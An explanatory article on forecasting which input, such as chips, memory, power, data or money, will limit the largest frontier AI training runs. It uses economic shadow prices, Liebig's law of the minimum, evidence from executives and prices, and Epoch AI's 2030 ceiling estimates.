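# Forecasting which resource constraints will limit frontier AI progress

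## What frontier AI development consumes, and what it means for one resource to limit it

Frontier AI development means building and running the most capable AI models. Only a few companies do it, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). They need chips, memory, electricity, data, skilled staff and security work, as well as the money to pay for them. Supplies of these inputs grow at different rates, and at any given time one input usually limits a developer more than the others do. Forecasting how fast AI will advance therefore depends partly on forecasting which input will run short.

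### From the chip factory to the user

Developing a frontier model requires AI chips, processors built to do huge amounts of arithmetic in parallel. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from a nonprofit that tracks the industry, describes how companies make them. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and a few others design the processors. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures nearly all of them, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. A processor can work only as fast as data reach it, so it needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory that sit beside it. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of this memory. Advanced packaging then joins processor and memory into one chip. Chip output grows "only as fast as the slowest link" in this chain.

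Chips differ in speed, so analysts add them up in H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. They divide a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiply by the number of chips, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPU chips, or 2 million H100-equivalents, in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

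The H100-equivalent measures a chip's rated arithmetic speed but not its memory or its links to other chips, which matter a good deal when a model is answering users. On an index that includes them, capacity for agentic work (long tasks that a model carries out by itself) grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Two fleets with the same number of H100-equivalents can therefore do different amounts of useful work.

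The chips go to data centres, which supply power, cooling and network connections. Their power capacity is measured here in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, as the largest in November 2026, with an estimated capacity of about 1.04 GW for computing hardware alone. The site may draw less than this at a given moment. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 0.8 GW on average.

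Spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment is capital expenditure, or capex. Epoch AI estimates New Carlisle's capital cost at $35 billion and its computing power at roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents. That is about $50,000 per H100-equivalent.

Lead time is the wait between ordering a resource or facility and being able to use it. The largest data centres now go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Chips take less time. Epoch AI estimates that factories make the processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and package it about 8 weeks before shipment. New power supply can take longer than either. In a 2024 study of the limits to scaling, Epoch AI estimated that a developer would need to plan three to five years ahead to get large amounts of power.

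Once the site is running, the developer can train a model. The chips process text, images and other data, and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The size of the run is its training compute, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. To train Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model, Meta used 16,000 H100s for 72 days. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision Meta chose, so at full speed the cluster would have performed about 10²⁶ FLOP. It actually performed 4 × 10²⁵, about 40% of that. At 1,700 watts per chip, including cooling and supporting hardware, the cluster needed 27 megawatts, about a fortieth of New Carlisle's capacity.

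The largest training run on public record is still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, though larger runs have probably taken place since. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a speculative figure of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the biggest models of 2026.

The main training run uses only part of the resources that go into a frontier model. Researchers first try out many ideas on smaller models, and in 2024 such experiments took most of the computing power that OpenAI devoted to research and development. Experiments need both skilled staff and chips, so the two are hard to separate. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that improvements increasingly come after the main training run, when developers refine a model for particular tasks or let it use more computing power for each answer.

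Inference, which means running a trained model to produce answers for users, requires the same chips as research. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, with around a billion users, split its computing power about evenly between inference and research and development in 2025. A surge of customers can leave fewer chips for developing the next model, unless the revenue they bring in buys more chips in time.

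OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from cloud companies, so much of the capital spending behind their models appears in other firms' accounts. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Across the leading companies that publish a breakdown, chips and computing time make up 54% to 62% of spending, and salaries and all other costs make up the rest.

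Each of these steps also requires security work. A finished model is a file of weights, and a thief who copies it gets the result of all these steps without paying for them. Guarding the file takes staff and equipment, and strict controls can slow down the researchers who need to work with it.

### What it means for a constraint to bind

Economists have an exact way to describe a limiting resource. Suppose a developer wants as much output as possible, where output could be the size of a training run or the pace of research. It uses amounts x₁, x₂, …, xₙ of n inputs, and it can get at most b₁, b₂, …, bₙ of them. The problem is to

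maximise f(x₁, …, xₙ) subject to xᵢ ≤ bᵢ for every input i.

If V is the best output the developer can reach with those supplies, the shadow price of input i is how much V rises when the developer gets one more unit of i and no more of anything else. For small changes, it is the derivative ∂V/∂bᵢ. An input in surplus has a shadow price of zero, because the developer already has more than it can use. In the textbook sense, any input with a positive shadow price is a binding constraint, and several can bind at once. Forecasters who speak of *the* binding constraint usually make the stronger claim that a small increase in this input would raise output now, while more of the others would add little.

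Suppose a data centre has enough power for 100,000 chips but has only 80,000, all of them running. One more chip would add one chip's worth of work, while one more megawatt would add nothing, because power for 20,000 chips already goes unused. Chips are therefore the binding constraint, and the shadow price of power is zero.

The owner now buys 40,000 more chips, for a total of 120,000. There is only enough power to run 100,000 of them, so the binding constraint has moved from chips to power. Another chip would cost as much as before but add no computing capacity for now. If each chip needs 1,700 watts, another megawatt would run 588 of the 20,000 idle chips.

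With exactly 100,000 chips, output would rise only if both chips and power increased, but losing some of either would reduce it.

A shadow price per chip can't be compared directly with one per megawatt. To compare them, we can estimate the effect of a 1% increase in each input, or convert the gain from an extra unit into money and compare it with the input's market price. A developer who could buy freely would keep buying chips until the last one was worth no more than it cost. Epoch AI notes that leaders at most of the major AI companies have said publicly that they want more chips than they can get. If so, an extra chip is worth more to them than its price, and supply rather than expense limits how many they buy. These statements are fairly weak evidence, though, because executives have reasons to talk up demand.

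### High costs, delays and physical limits

An input can be expensive without limiting production. Epoch AI finds that packaging fell to 15% of the component cost of AI chips, while processors stayed near 13–14% and memory rose to 63%. Packaging and processors had similar shares of cost, but their supply was very different. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's capacity for the type of packaging AI chips use, but only about 12% of advanced processor production. A chip designer short of processors could therefore try to outbid phone makers for factory time, but there was almost nobody to outbid for packaging.

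Manufacturers build this packaging capacity largely for AI chips, so AI's 90% share would probably be high even in a slack year and does not by itself prove a shortage. But with so little going to other uses, AI companies could not have gained much by drawing supply away from them. Memory was costly and scarce, and Epoch AI judged high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to be perhaps the most binding constraint on chip production in late 2025.

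A delay is a shortage that is expected to end. For example, chips can arrive before their data centre is ready, and the unfinished building then limits output until it is completed. Whether a delay matters to a forecast depends on how the lead time compares with the forecast's horizon. If a large site takes under two years to build, a lack of finished buildings in 2026 is poor evidence of a shortage in 2030. But if power supply takes three to five years to arrange, companies that put off arranging it in 2026 could still be short of power in 2030.

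Finally, a physical limit can exist without having any effect yet. Each step of a training run takes some minimum time because data must pass through the model and back, so a run of a few months can include only a limited number of steps. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that this "latency wall" would cap runs at between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP on the hardware of the time. Even the lower figure is 6,000 times the compute used in Grok 4's training run. The wall more or less exists, but its shadow price today is zero. By contrast, HBM was in short supply even though no law of physics stops manufacturers from making more of it.

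### Why relieving one constraint exposes the next

The idea that the scarcest input limits progress comes from farming. Carl Sprengel formulated it in 1840, and Justus von Liebig made it famous as the law of the minimum. It says that a plant's growth depends on the nutrient that is scarcest relative to the plant's needs, so adding more of a plentiful nutrient does nothing. The usual illustration is a barrel with staves of unequal length, which holds water only up to the top of the shortest stave. Lengthening that stave lets the water rise until it reaches the top of the next shortest.

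Experiments with bacteria have shown something close to this. In *Evolutionary implications of Liebig's law of the minimum*, populations grew in an environment poor in several nutrients, and magnesium limited their growth first. After they adapted to the lack of magnesium, nitrogen began to affect their growth and may have limited it.

Eliyahu Goldratt applied a similar idea to factories in his 1984 novel *The Goal*. According to his theory of constraints, every system has a limiting factor, and managers should concentrate on it. His five steps are to find the constraint, get the most out of it, fit everything else around it, expand it, and then look for the new constraint instead of carrying on from habit. In a 2025 *Bookmarks* column for RCR Wireless, Sean Kinney applied these steps to electricity for AI. Companies could, for instance, time chip deliveries to match sites that have power,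 and invest in their own generators. He expected that once power was no longer the constraint, the next would be something like cooling, fibre, permits or skilled labour.

Kinney named power as the bottleneck in the same year that Epoch AI named memory. Both can be right, because Kinney was writing about building data centres and Epoch AI about making chips. A forecast of the limiting resource therefore has to specify which system it covers.

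Companies put their money and attention into whichever resource is holding them back, so the supply of that resource tends to grow fastest. If they plan well, several resources end up close to limiting progress at the same time, and a small error in the forecast supply of one of them is enough to change which becomes the limit first.

### When inputs can replace each other

Developers can often substitute one input for another, which the barrel picture doesn't allow for. Nvidia's B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as the older A100, so a company short of power can buy newer chips. One that is short of chips can train for longer. If the local grid can't supply enough power, a developer may be able to spread a training run over several sites, though this requires more networking.

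Ecologists have a formula that covers both cases. The *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* describe growth that depends on several essential resources R₁, R₂, … as

growth = [(c₁R₁)ⁿ + (c₂R₂)ⁿ + …]^(1/n),

where the c's convert each resource into a common unit and n is a negative number. As n falls towards minus infinity, the formula turns into Liebig's minimum. Economists use the same form with a wider range of n, and describe it by the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − n), which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, no replacement is possible.

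Take the data centre with 80,000 chips and power for 100,000, and give the two inputs equal weight. The formula then yields these gains in output:

| n | Elasticity of substitution | Gain from 10% more chips | Gain from 10% more power |
|---|---|---|---|
| minus infinity (Liebig) | 0 | 10% | 0% |
| −10 | 0.09 | 8.4% | 0.6% |
| −1 | 0.5 | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| 1 (perfect substitutes) | infinite | 4.4% | 5.6% |

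Calling chips the binding constraint makes sense in the top two rows. In the third, chips are still the scarcer input, but more power helps almost as much. In the last row the term is no longer meaningful, because adding 10% more power gives the larger gain only because there is more power to begin with. The same shortage can therefore stop a developer or merely inconvenience it, depending on a number that researchers have to estimate from data and that is still disputed for AI research.

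Even biologists have become wary of the strict law of the minimum. *Finding Liebig’s law of the minimum* (Tang and Riley, 2021) compared it with two models in which nutrients limit growth jointly, and found it the least accurate of the three on data from algae and plants. *Temperature‐dependent responses to light and nutrients in phytoplankton* reports that several resources usually limit whole communities at once, partly because different species need different resources.

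AI developers differ in a similar way. Google DeepMind shares Google's enormous fleet of chips with Google's cloud customers and other products. Anthropic owns very little hardware and depends on what cloud companies will rent to it. One could be short of chips while the other was short of money, and any single binding constraint on frontier AI would then be an average over companies in different positions.

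## Stating the forecast and testing which resource limits progress now

The question "What will be the bottleneck for AI?" has a checkable answer only if the forecaster specifies five things: the output, who produces it, the date, the growth rate to be sustained, and the acceptable price. Changing any one of these can change the answer.

### Five choices that define the question

The output could be the largest training run, total computing power, service to users, or model capability. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At 40% of full speed, that fleet could perform about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, ten times the compute of Grok 4's training run. OpenAI therefore had enough chips for a far larger run than Grok 4's, if it could spare them from other work and link them together. The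 total number of chips matters more directly for service to users, since almost any working chip can be used to answer their questions. Capability also depends on skilled researchers, because better methods can improve a model without more chips.

The limiting resource can depend on the actor, because supplies differ between countries and companies. US export controls bar Nvidia's Blackwell chips from China. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that a rack of B300s, which are Blackwell chips, sells for about $600,000 internationally but fetched $2.8 million in China. A Chinese developer may therefore be short of chips while an American one has chips but nowhere to install them. A single company can also grow by taking a larger share of the world's chips, which the world as a whole can't do.

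Which supplies can be expanded in time depends on the forecast's target date. In TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chairman C.C. Wei said the company now works with customers at least two to three years ahead. Construction of its second Arizona factory had already finished, but volume production was not due to start until the second half of 2027. Developers who want more chips in early 2027 mostly have to compete for the output of existing factories, but there is time to build new ones for 2030.

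If the largest run doubled in size every year from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025, it would reach about 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP by the end of 2029. If it quadrupled every year, which is close to the trend up to early 2025, it would reach 2.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 23 times as much. Supplies that are ample for doubling could therefore be far too small for quadrupling. Money could also run out. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers can no longer increase their share of the world's chips, fourfold annual growth in their computing power would require capital expenditure to more than double every year. If spending stayed flat, the stock of chips could still grow for years, but more slowly.

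Finally, the size of a shortage depends on the price. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made this point in BG2's *All things AI w @altcap @sama & @satyanadella. A Halloween Special*, a podcast episode recorded on 30 October 2025. He said that if the price of computing fell by a factor of 100, usage would rise by much more than that, because people would find uses that make no economic sense today. At a low enough price, every input is scarce. Conversely, the Chinese rack buyer can find no racks at $600,000 but can find some at $2.8 million, where the limit is the buyer's budget.

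### Four tests of what binds today

Before forecasting the constraint of 2029, it helps to know today's. Four kinds of evidence bear on this, and all of them can mislead.

Prices are the easiest to observe. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of renting one AI chip for an hour (a GPU-hour) had risen by about 30% that year, and named Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely cause. By late October, rents had risen since January by 160% for Nvidia's H200, 120% for the newer B200 and 35% for the H100, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, which used figures from the data provider Ornn. Chips normally get cheaper to rent as they age, so these increases are good evidence that computing power was scarce.

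GPU rental prices are much weaker evidence about which input was scarce. The rent covers the chip, the building space and the electricity, so a shortage of any of these raises it. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), a Russian article on the same Ornn data, cautions that the figures don't account for the availability of hardware, data-centre capacity or power. Separate prices for each input would be more informative. A chip shortage should push resale prices above list price, while a shortage of powered buildings should raise their rents and leave uninstalled chips selling at a discount.

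The measured rental price also depends on the index used. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared two measures from mid-October. In an index of actual transactions, an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, or 29% higher. That gap is about as large as the whole rise that Epoch AI reported in May.

Idle stocks are a second kind of evidence. Chips in a warehouse suggest a shortage of buildings or power, and an empty building with electricity suggests a shortage of chips. In a fast-growing industry, though, a lot of equipment is always waiting for installation. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. If chips start work one quarter after their sale, about 4 million of these would have been idle simply because installation takes time, and if they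 take two quarters, about 8 million. An idle stock is better evidence of a constraint when it is larger than normal installation delays would explain.

Sellers who don't raise prices enough have to ration. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that in late March 2026, heavy users of Anthropic's Claude models were reaching five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes. Lennart Heim, a researcher who studies computing power, says in the same article that AI companies currently prefer such limits to higher prices. If he is right, prices understate the shortage. But flat-rate pricing can also lead to rationing. A $20 monthly subscription lets heavy users consume more than $20 worth of computing power, so the company would have a reason to limit them even if it had spare chips.

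Waiting lists can also mislead, because buyers who expect to receive only part of an order have a reason to ask for too much. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese customers have ordered more than 6 million of one Nvidia card that complies with export rules, at least twice the number Nvidia could reportedly make in 2027. Some of those customers may have ordered more than they need.

The most direct test is to offer buyers more of one input and see what they do, because this comes closest to measuring its shadow price. In the quarter to June 2026, Microsoft got more work out of its existing processors and opened some new capacity early. On the company's 29 July earnings call, chief financial officer Amy Hood said that the extra capacity was "quickly monetized". Microsoft could evidently have sold more computing power than it had, but "capacity" here means working chips in powered buildings,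 so we can't tell from the sales whether chips or powered buildings were missing. A clean test would be to offer chips and power separately. Even then, a buyer might take chips it can't yet install, either for a building due next year or to keep them from a competitor.

Forecasting which resource will limit progress requires knowing the size of any current surplus as well as the growth rates. A teaching calculator from Stanford labels energy "binding" because its supply grows 15% a year, more slowly than that of any other input, while chip production grows 45%. The calculator's makers call it a toy, not a forecasting model. If there is now twice as much power as the chips need, then at those rates the chips would take three years to use up the surplus, and longer if they became more efficient.

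### Nadella on powered buildings and Wei on silicon

Two executives gave apparently contradictory answers within eleven weeks. In the BG2 episode, host Brad Gerstner asked Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, whether there might soon be too much computing power. Nadella replied that his biggest issue was power, and finishing buildings fast enough near a source of it. He said chips could end up in inventory because he couldn't plug them in. "It's not a supply issue of chips," he said; he lacked "warm shells". Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft CEO says the company doesn't have enough electricity* explains that a shell is a data-centre building without its computers. A warm shell has the power and other services that chips need.

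Wei gave the other answer on TSMC's call of 15 January 2026, when an analyst asked whether the company considered electricity supply in its planning. He said he had asked cloud companies the same question, and they told him that they had started working on power five or six years earlier and that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck". He also said that TSMC's capacity was "very tight" and that narrowing the gap would take extremely hard work that year and the next.

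Neither statement is perfect evidence. Nadella was speaking about his own company, but he didn't say how many chips were idle or for how long, and some idle stock is normal. Wei was repeating what unnamed customers had told him. Those customers had a reason to emphasize their need for chips, because they wanted TSMC to build more factories, and Wei was defending a plan to spend $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026. He checked whether the demand was real by asking cloud companies for evidence that AI was helping their business and by looking at their finances. That makes it less likely that they exaggerated their needs, but it doesn't show that power was plentiful.

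The test of idle stocks therefore suggests that buildings and power were Microsoft's constraint in late 2025. Rationing suggests that chips were the wider industry's constraint, since TSMC reported that cloud companies, which normally buy from its customers, were asking it directly for capacity. Rental prices don't help much to identify the constraint. On the Ornn data, H100 and B200 rents fell to about 23% below their January level during the first quarter of 2026, and began to recover only in April and May. This fall is hard to reconcile with a severe shortage of computing power at the time. The Ornn data are also hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figure of a 30% rise by May, unless the two come from different measures.

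Microsoft's purchases are more revealing. On the company's earnings call of 29 October 2025, the day before Nadella's remark, Hood said that over the past few years Microsoft had been short of "the space or the power" for its processors, not of processors. She also announced higher spending on processors and expected capacity to stay short until at least the end of the fiscal year in June. The higher spending suggests that Microsoft was expecting new buildings, since it would have little reason to buy more processors if it had nowhere to put them.

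This suggests how both executives could be right. Imagine a cloud company with 100,000 chips and powered space for 80,000. Buildings under construction will bring its space to 250,000 chips by the end of next year, but its suppliers have promised only enough chips to bring its total to 200,000. Today the company needs more warm shells, and another chip would be useless to it. By the end of next year it will be short of chips instead, and it has to ask TSMC for them now because new chip capacity takes so long to arrange. Its chief executive could truthfully complain about a shortage of buildings in a podcast and a shortage of chips in a meeting with Wei.

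Most likely, a shortage of powered buildings limited what Microsoft could run in late 2025, while chip supply limited what the whole industry could add over the following year or two. Neither limit is much of a guide to 2029, because companies could have built more chip factories and power stations by then.

### A question for the end of 2029

A forecaster who wants to be held to an answer could ask:

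> Which input will do most to keep the largest AI training run completed by 31 December 2029 below 2.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP?

The threshold is roughly where fourfold annual growth from Grok 4 would lead. The following rules settle the answer:

1. The output is the training compute of a single model, including any training after the main run. Epoch AI's central estimate decides which run is the largest. If Epoch AI no longer publishes one, the judges make their own.
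2. The actor is the developer that completed that run, in whatever country it is based.
3. If the run reaches 2.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the answer is "none". Some input will still bind in the strict sense, but the trend will have held.
4. Otherwise the possible answers are chips (including their memory and packaging), power and powered buildings, training data, money, security, another input such as skilled staff, or no single input.
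5. An input counts as short if the developer could not have got more of it in time by paying up to 50% above the usual contract price. If it could have bought more of everything it needed on those terms but did not, the answer is money.
6. Chips that the developer kept for customers or experiments count as a shortage of chips if it was trying to buy more.
7. Security is the answer if the developer had the means for a larger run but cancelled, shrank or delayed it in order to protect its models from theft or to stop them from causing harm.
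8. If several inputs were short, the answer is the one of which 10% more would have enlarged the run most. If the judges can't separate the leading two, the answer is "no single input".
9. Three judges with no financial interest in AI developers or their suppliers decide by majority on 31 December 2030, using evidence published by then. If no answer gets two votes, it is "no single input". An executive's statement counts only if at least one of the four tests supports it.
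10. For rental prices, the judges use three-month averages of actual transactions, not advertised rates.

Rule 5 includes a price limit because a desperate buyer can nearly always find a little more of something, as the Chinese market for B300 racks shows. Rule 10 uses averages to guard against short-lived jumps. The price of renting an H100 for an hour rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to 7 September 2026, according to *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026), so chips would seem scarcer to a judge who looked only at the last day than to one who looked only at the first.

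## Estimating the largest training run each resource allows

One way to answer a question like this is to estimate each resource's ceiling, the largest training run its future supply would allow. The resource with the lowest ceiling should limit training first. Epoch AI's much-cited *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* took this approach in August 2024. Training compute was then growing about fourfold a year, and at that rate runs would reach about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in six years, close to the 2.5 × 10²⁹ threshold in the question above. The study examined whether power, chips, data and the latency wall would allow a run of that size.

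### Turning a supply forecast into FLOP

The forecaster first estimates how much of the resource will exist in the target year, then multiplies by the share that one developer could devote to one run, and finally converts the result into FLOP. For chips the conversion is

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × fraction of peak achieved × length of the run.

An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Sixteen million of them, working at 40% of that speed for six months, would perform 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. To estimate the limit set by power, the forecaster replaces the number of chips and the speed of each with the available watts and the operations per second that a chip performs per watt.

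### The power a run would need

Epoch AI started from the power Meta needed to train Llama 3.1 405B. The cluster of 16,000 H100s required 27 megawatts, or 1,700 watts per chip. The chip itself draws 700 watts. The rest of the server and the network roughly double that, and cooling and power distribution add another 20%.

A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 5,000 times larger. If nothing else changed, it would need about 135 GW, more than a quarter of the average output of all US power stations in 2023. But three trends reduce this. Chips had been getting 1.28 times as efficient each year, which makes a factor of about 4 over six years. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers gives another factor of 2. Training runs had also been getting 20% longer each year, and a run that lasts three times as long needs only a third as much power at any moment. Together these make a factor of 4 × 2 × 3 = 24, so

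27 MW × 5,000 ÷ 24 ≈ 5,600 MW, or roughly 6 GW.

Unlike the other two factors, a longer run lowers the power needed only by spreading the same energy over more time. Llama 3.1 took 72 days to train, so tripling the length means 216 days, and a company afraid of being overtaken may not want to spend seven months training one model. If the same run had to finish in 72 days, it would need about 17 GW.

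### The power one developer could get

On the supply side, Epoch AI looked only at the United States. American data centres drew a little over 20 GW on average and typically run at around half their rated capacity, which implies a capacity of about 40 GW. At 15% annual growth, it would reach about 90 GW by 2030. Ordinary computing, such as websites and business software, would need 60 GW of that if it grew 8% a year, which leaves 30 GW for AI. AI data centres in North America had about 3 GW of capacity at the end of 2023.

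Companies would share the 30 GW. The best guess in the study was that the largest company would hold 33% of AI capacity and could put 80% of its share into a single run. That run could therefore use about 26% of the 30 GW, or about 8 GW. A run that continues the trend needs 6 GW, so on these central figures it fits with about 2 GW to spare.

The 30 GW is a small difference between two larger numbers, so it is sensitive to the assumed growth rate. If total capacity grew 12% a year instead of 15%, only 19 GW would be left for AI, and one run could get about 5 GW, too little to continue the trend. At 18%, there would be 48 GW for AI and more than 12 GW for one run. The study's range of achievable growth rates was 10% to 30%, which helps explain why its final range for a single run was so wide, at 2 to 45 GW.

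No single campus was likely to supply 8 GW, so the run would probably have to span several sites that exchange model updates throughout training. Google had already trained Gemini Ultra across more than one data centre. Epoch AI estimated that the links between sites would support runs of at least 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, so power looked like a tighter constraint than the links.

### Ceilings from chips, data and latency

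For chips, Epoch AI assumed that production would grow between 30% and 100% a year, in line with suppliers' plans for advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, and that each generation would be faster. After similar deductions for other companies and for serving users, the median estimate was 100 million H100-equivalents for one run, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Epoch AI also considered an extreme case in which TSMC made only AI chips on its most advanced production lines until 2030, which raised the ceiling roughly tenfold.

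Data need a different conversion. Language models learn from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes about 6 FLOP per token for each of the model's parameters (another name for its weights), and a common rule, Chinchilla scaling, recommends about 20 tokens per parameter. With D tokens, the ideal model has D/20 parameters, so

training compute = 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 D².

Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion tokens of text after removing duplicates. For that much text, the formula gives a largest run of 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, less than half the size of the trend run. Images and video might roughly double the stock, but this is uncertain because the study's estimates ranged from 2 to 290 tokens per image. After allowing for poor-quality data and repeated use of good data, Epoch AI estimated a stock of between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion tokens.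 Because the formula squares D, this fiftyfold range in tokens produces a more than 2,000-fold range in the size of the run.

These figures exclude synthetic data, meaning text that AI models generate for training other models. Generating enough of it would about double the computation needed for a run, according to a rough calculation in the study. If synthetic data worked at scale, developers who ran short of other data would need more chips instead.

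The latency wall depends on the minimum time needed to process each batch of training data. Chips process batches one after another, and beyond a certain size, larger batches help very little. The model's layers also run in sequence, and each requires four large matrix multiplications in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. On 2024 hardware, each multiplication took at least 13.7 microseconds, mostly to pass results between chips, so each layer added a minimum of about 110 microseconds per batch.

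A model with 900 layers would need about a tenth of a second per batch, so it could get through a little over 200 million batches in nine months. At GPT-4's rumoured batch size of 60 million tokens, that allows a training run of about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. Slower links between servers would lower the limit, and larger batches would raise it.

The table gives the resulting ceilings for 2030. Epoch AI meant each range to have an 80% chance of containing the true value.

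| Resource | What one run could use | Largest run, in FLOP | Compared with 2 × 10²⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | 0.05 to 1.5 times |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 0.1 to 10 times |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 0.5 to 25 times |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 0.3 to 1,000 times |
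| Latency | up to nine months of training | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | 15 to 500 times |

Epoch AI concluded that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade, and that power was likely to be the first limit on larger runs, followed by chips. It also said that power might be easier to expand than chip production, because the energy industry is less concentrated and had added capacity on a similar scale before.

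### Shares, plans and money

The 26% share came from one company, Google, at the start of 2024, when it had an estimated 400,000 to 1.4 million H100-equivalents out of a world total of 1.5 to 3.5 million. The assumption that 80% of a company's capacity could go to one run came from a theoretical argument. If training compute quadruples every year, and serving users takes as much compute as the previous year's training did, then training uses four times as much compute as serving users, or 80% of the total.

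Companies have divided their chips differently in practice. In 2025, OpenAI used only about half of its chips for research, which included experiments as well as training runs. If the largest run got a quarter of its developer's capacity instead of 80%, the 8 GW would shrink to 2.5 GW, less than half of what the trend run needs. A developer could still choose to concentrate its chips on one run, so 26% is better read as what a company could do than as a prediction of what it will do.

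Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 follow-up that Google DeepMind commissioned, estimates that a frontier training run was using about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing power, far below that limit. Training runs could therefore grow much faster than the stock of chips for a while. If runs keep growing fourfold a year while the stock grows 2.3-fold, a single run would reach 26% of the stock in about four years, near the end of 2029. After that, runs could outgrow the stock only if one developer took an even larger share.

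The growth rates have a different problem. Epoch AI took its 15% for data centres from the plans of utilities and the projections of analysts such as Goldman Sachs, which reflected the demand people expected at the time. A ceiling should reflect how much suppliers could build for customers willing to pay far more, so one based on old plans will be too low when demand exceeds expectations. Georgia Power, a utility, once raised its forecast of the electricity it would need by a factor of 17 within 18 months, mostly because of new data centres and factories.

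Newer, more ambitious plans don't solve this, because companies announce a lot of capacity that they haven't built. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, OpenAI's Stargate programme had 0.3 GW in operation in April 2026, out of more than 9 GW projected for 2029.

The 2024 study estimated that the hardware for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would cost about $200 billion, or half that if the run lasted twice as long. Whether anyone would spend that much was outside its scope. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* supports a similar figure, since a 6 GW facility would cost $180 billion at a typical $30 billion per gigawatt. A developer with $50 billion to spend could build only about 1.7 GW, however much power and however many chips were available. "Feasible" in the 2024 study therefore means that suppliers could support the run. Predicting what will limit it also requires an estimate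 of how much developers will spend.

### Several uncertain ceilings at once

Suppose a training run needs enough power, chips and data, and each has an 80% chance of being sufficient. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them suffice is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. Someone who checked each resource separately could easily overestimate the chance that the run is possible. For an 80% chance overall, each resource would need a 93% chance of being sufficient.

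But ceilings usually aren't independent. When investors are enthusiastic, they fund both chip factories and power equipment, so the two tend to be plentiful or scarce together. This positive correlation raises the chance that all three ceilings suffice. If the ceilings were perfectly correlated, the chance would be the full 80%. With normal distributions and a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, it would be about 61%. The correlation can also be negative, for example if companies with a fixed budget overspend on one input and have too little left for another. In the extreme case, where two shortages never occur together, the chance falls to 40%.

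Epoch AI's simulation assumes some correlation between its inputs, including a correlation of 0.5 between growth in US data-centre power and growth in chip production. Training for longer also raises both the power and chip ceilings, which makes them more correlated.

Even so, the study's published ranges leave more doubt about a 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP run than its conclusion suggests. If each 80% range is treated as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, power has about a 50% chance of supporting such a run, because 2 × 10²⁹ is exactly in the middle of its range. Chips and data each have about an 80% chance, and latency almost certainly isn't a problem. The chance that all four resources allow the run is about 33% if the ceilings are independent, and at most 50% however strongly they are correlated. Epoch AI could still reasonably call the run likely, because it considered its power figures conservative.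 They left out power stations that developers might pay for beyond what utilities were already planning. But the conclusion then depends on a judgement about that extra supply, which the published ranges don't include.

### The 2024 estimates in late 2026

Epoch AI does not appear to have published a retrospective on the study. *AI energy use*, which lists Epoch AI's energy research up to September 2026, does not include one. The ceilings are for 2030, so any assessment of them is provisional, but some of the study's assumptions can already be compared with later estimates.

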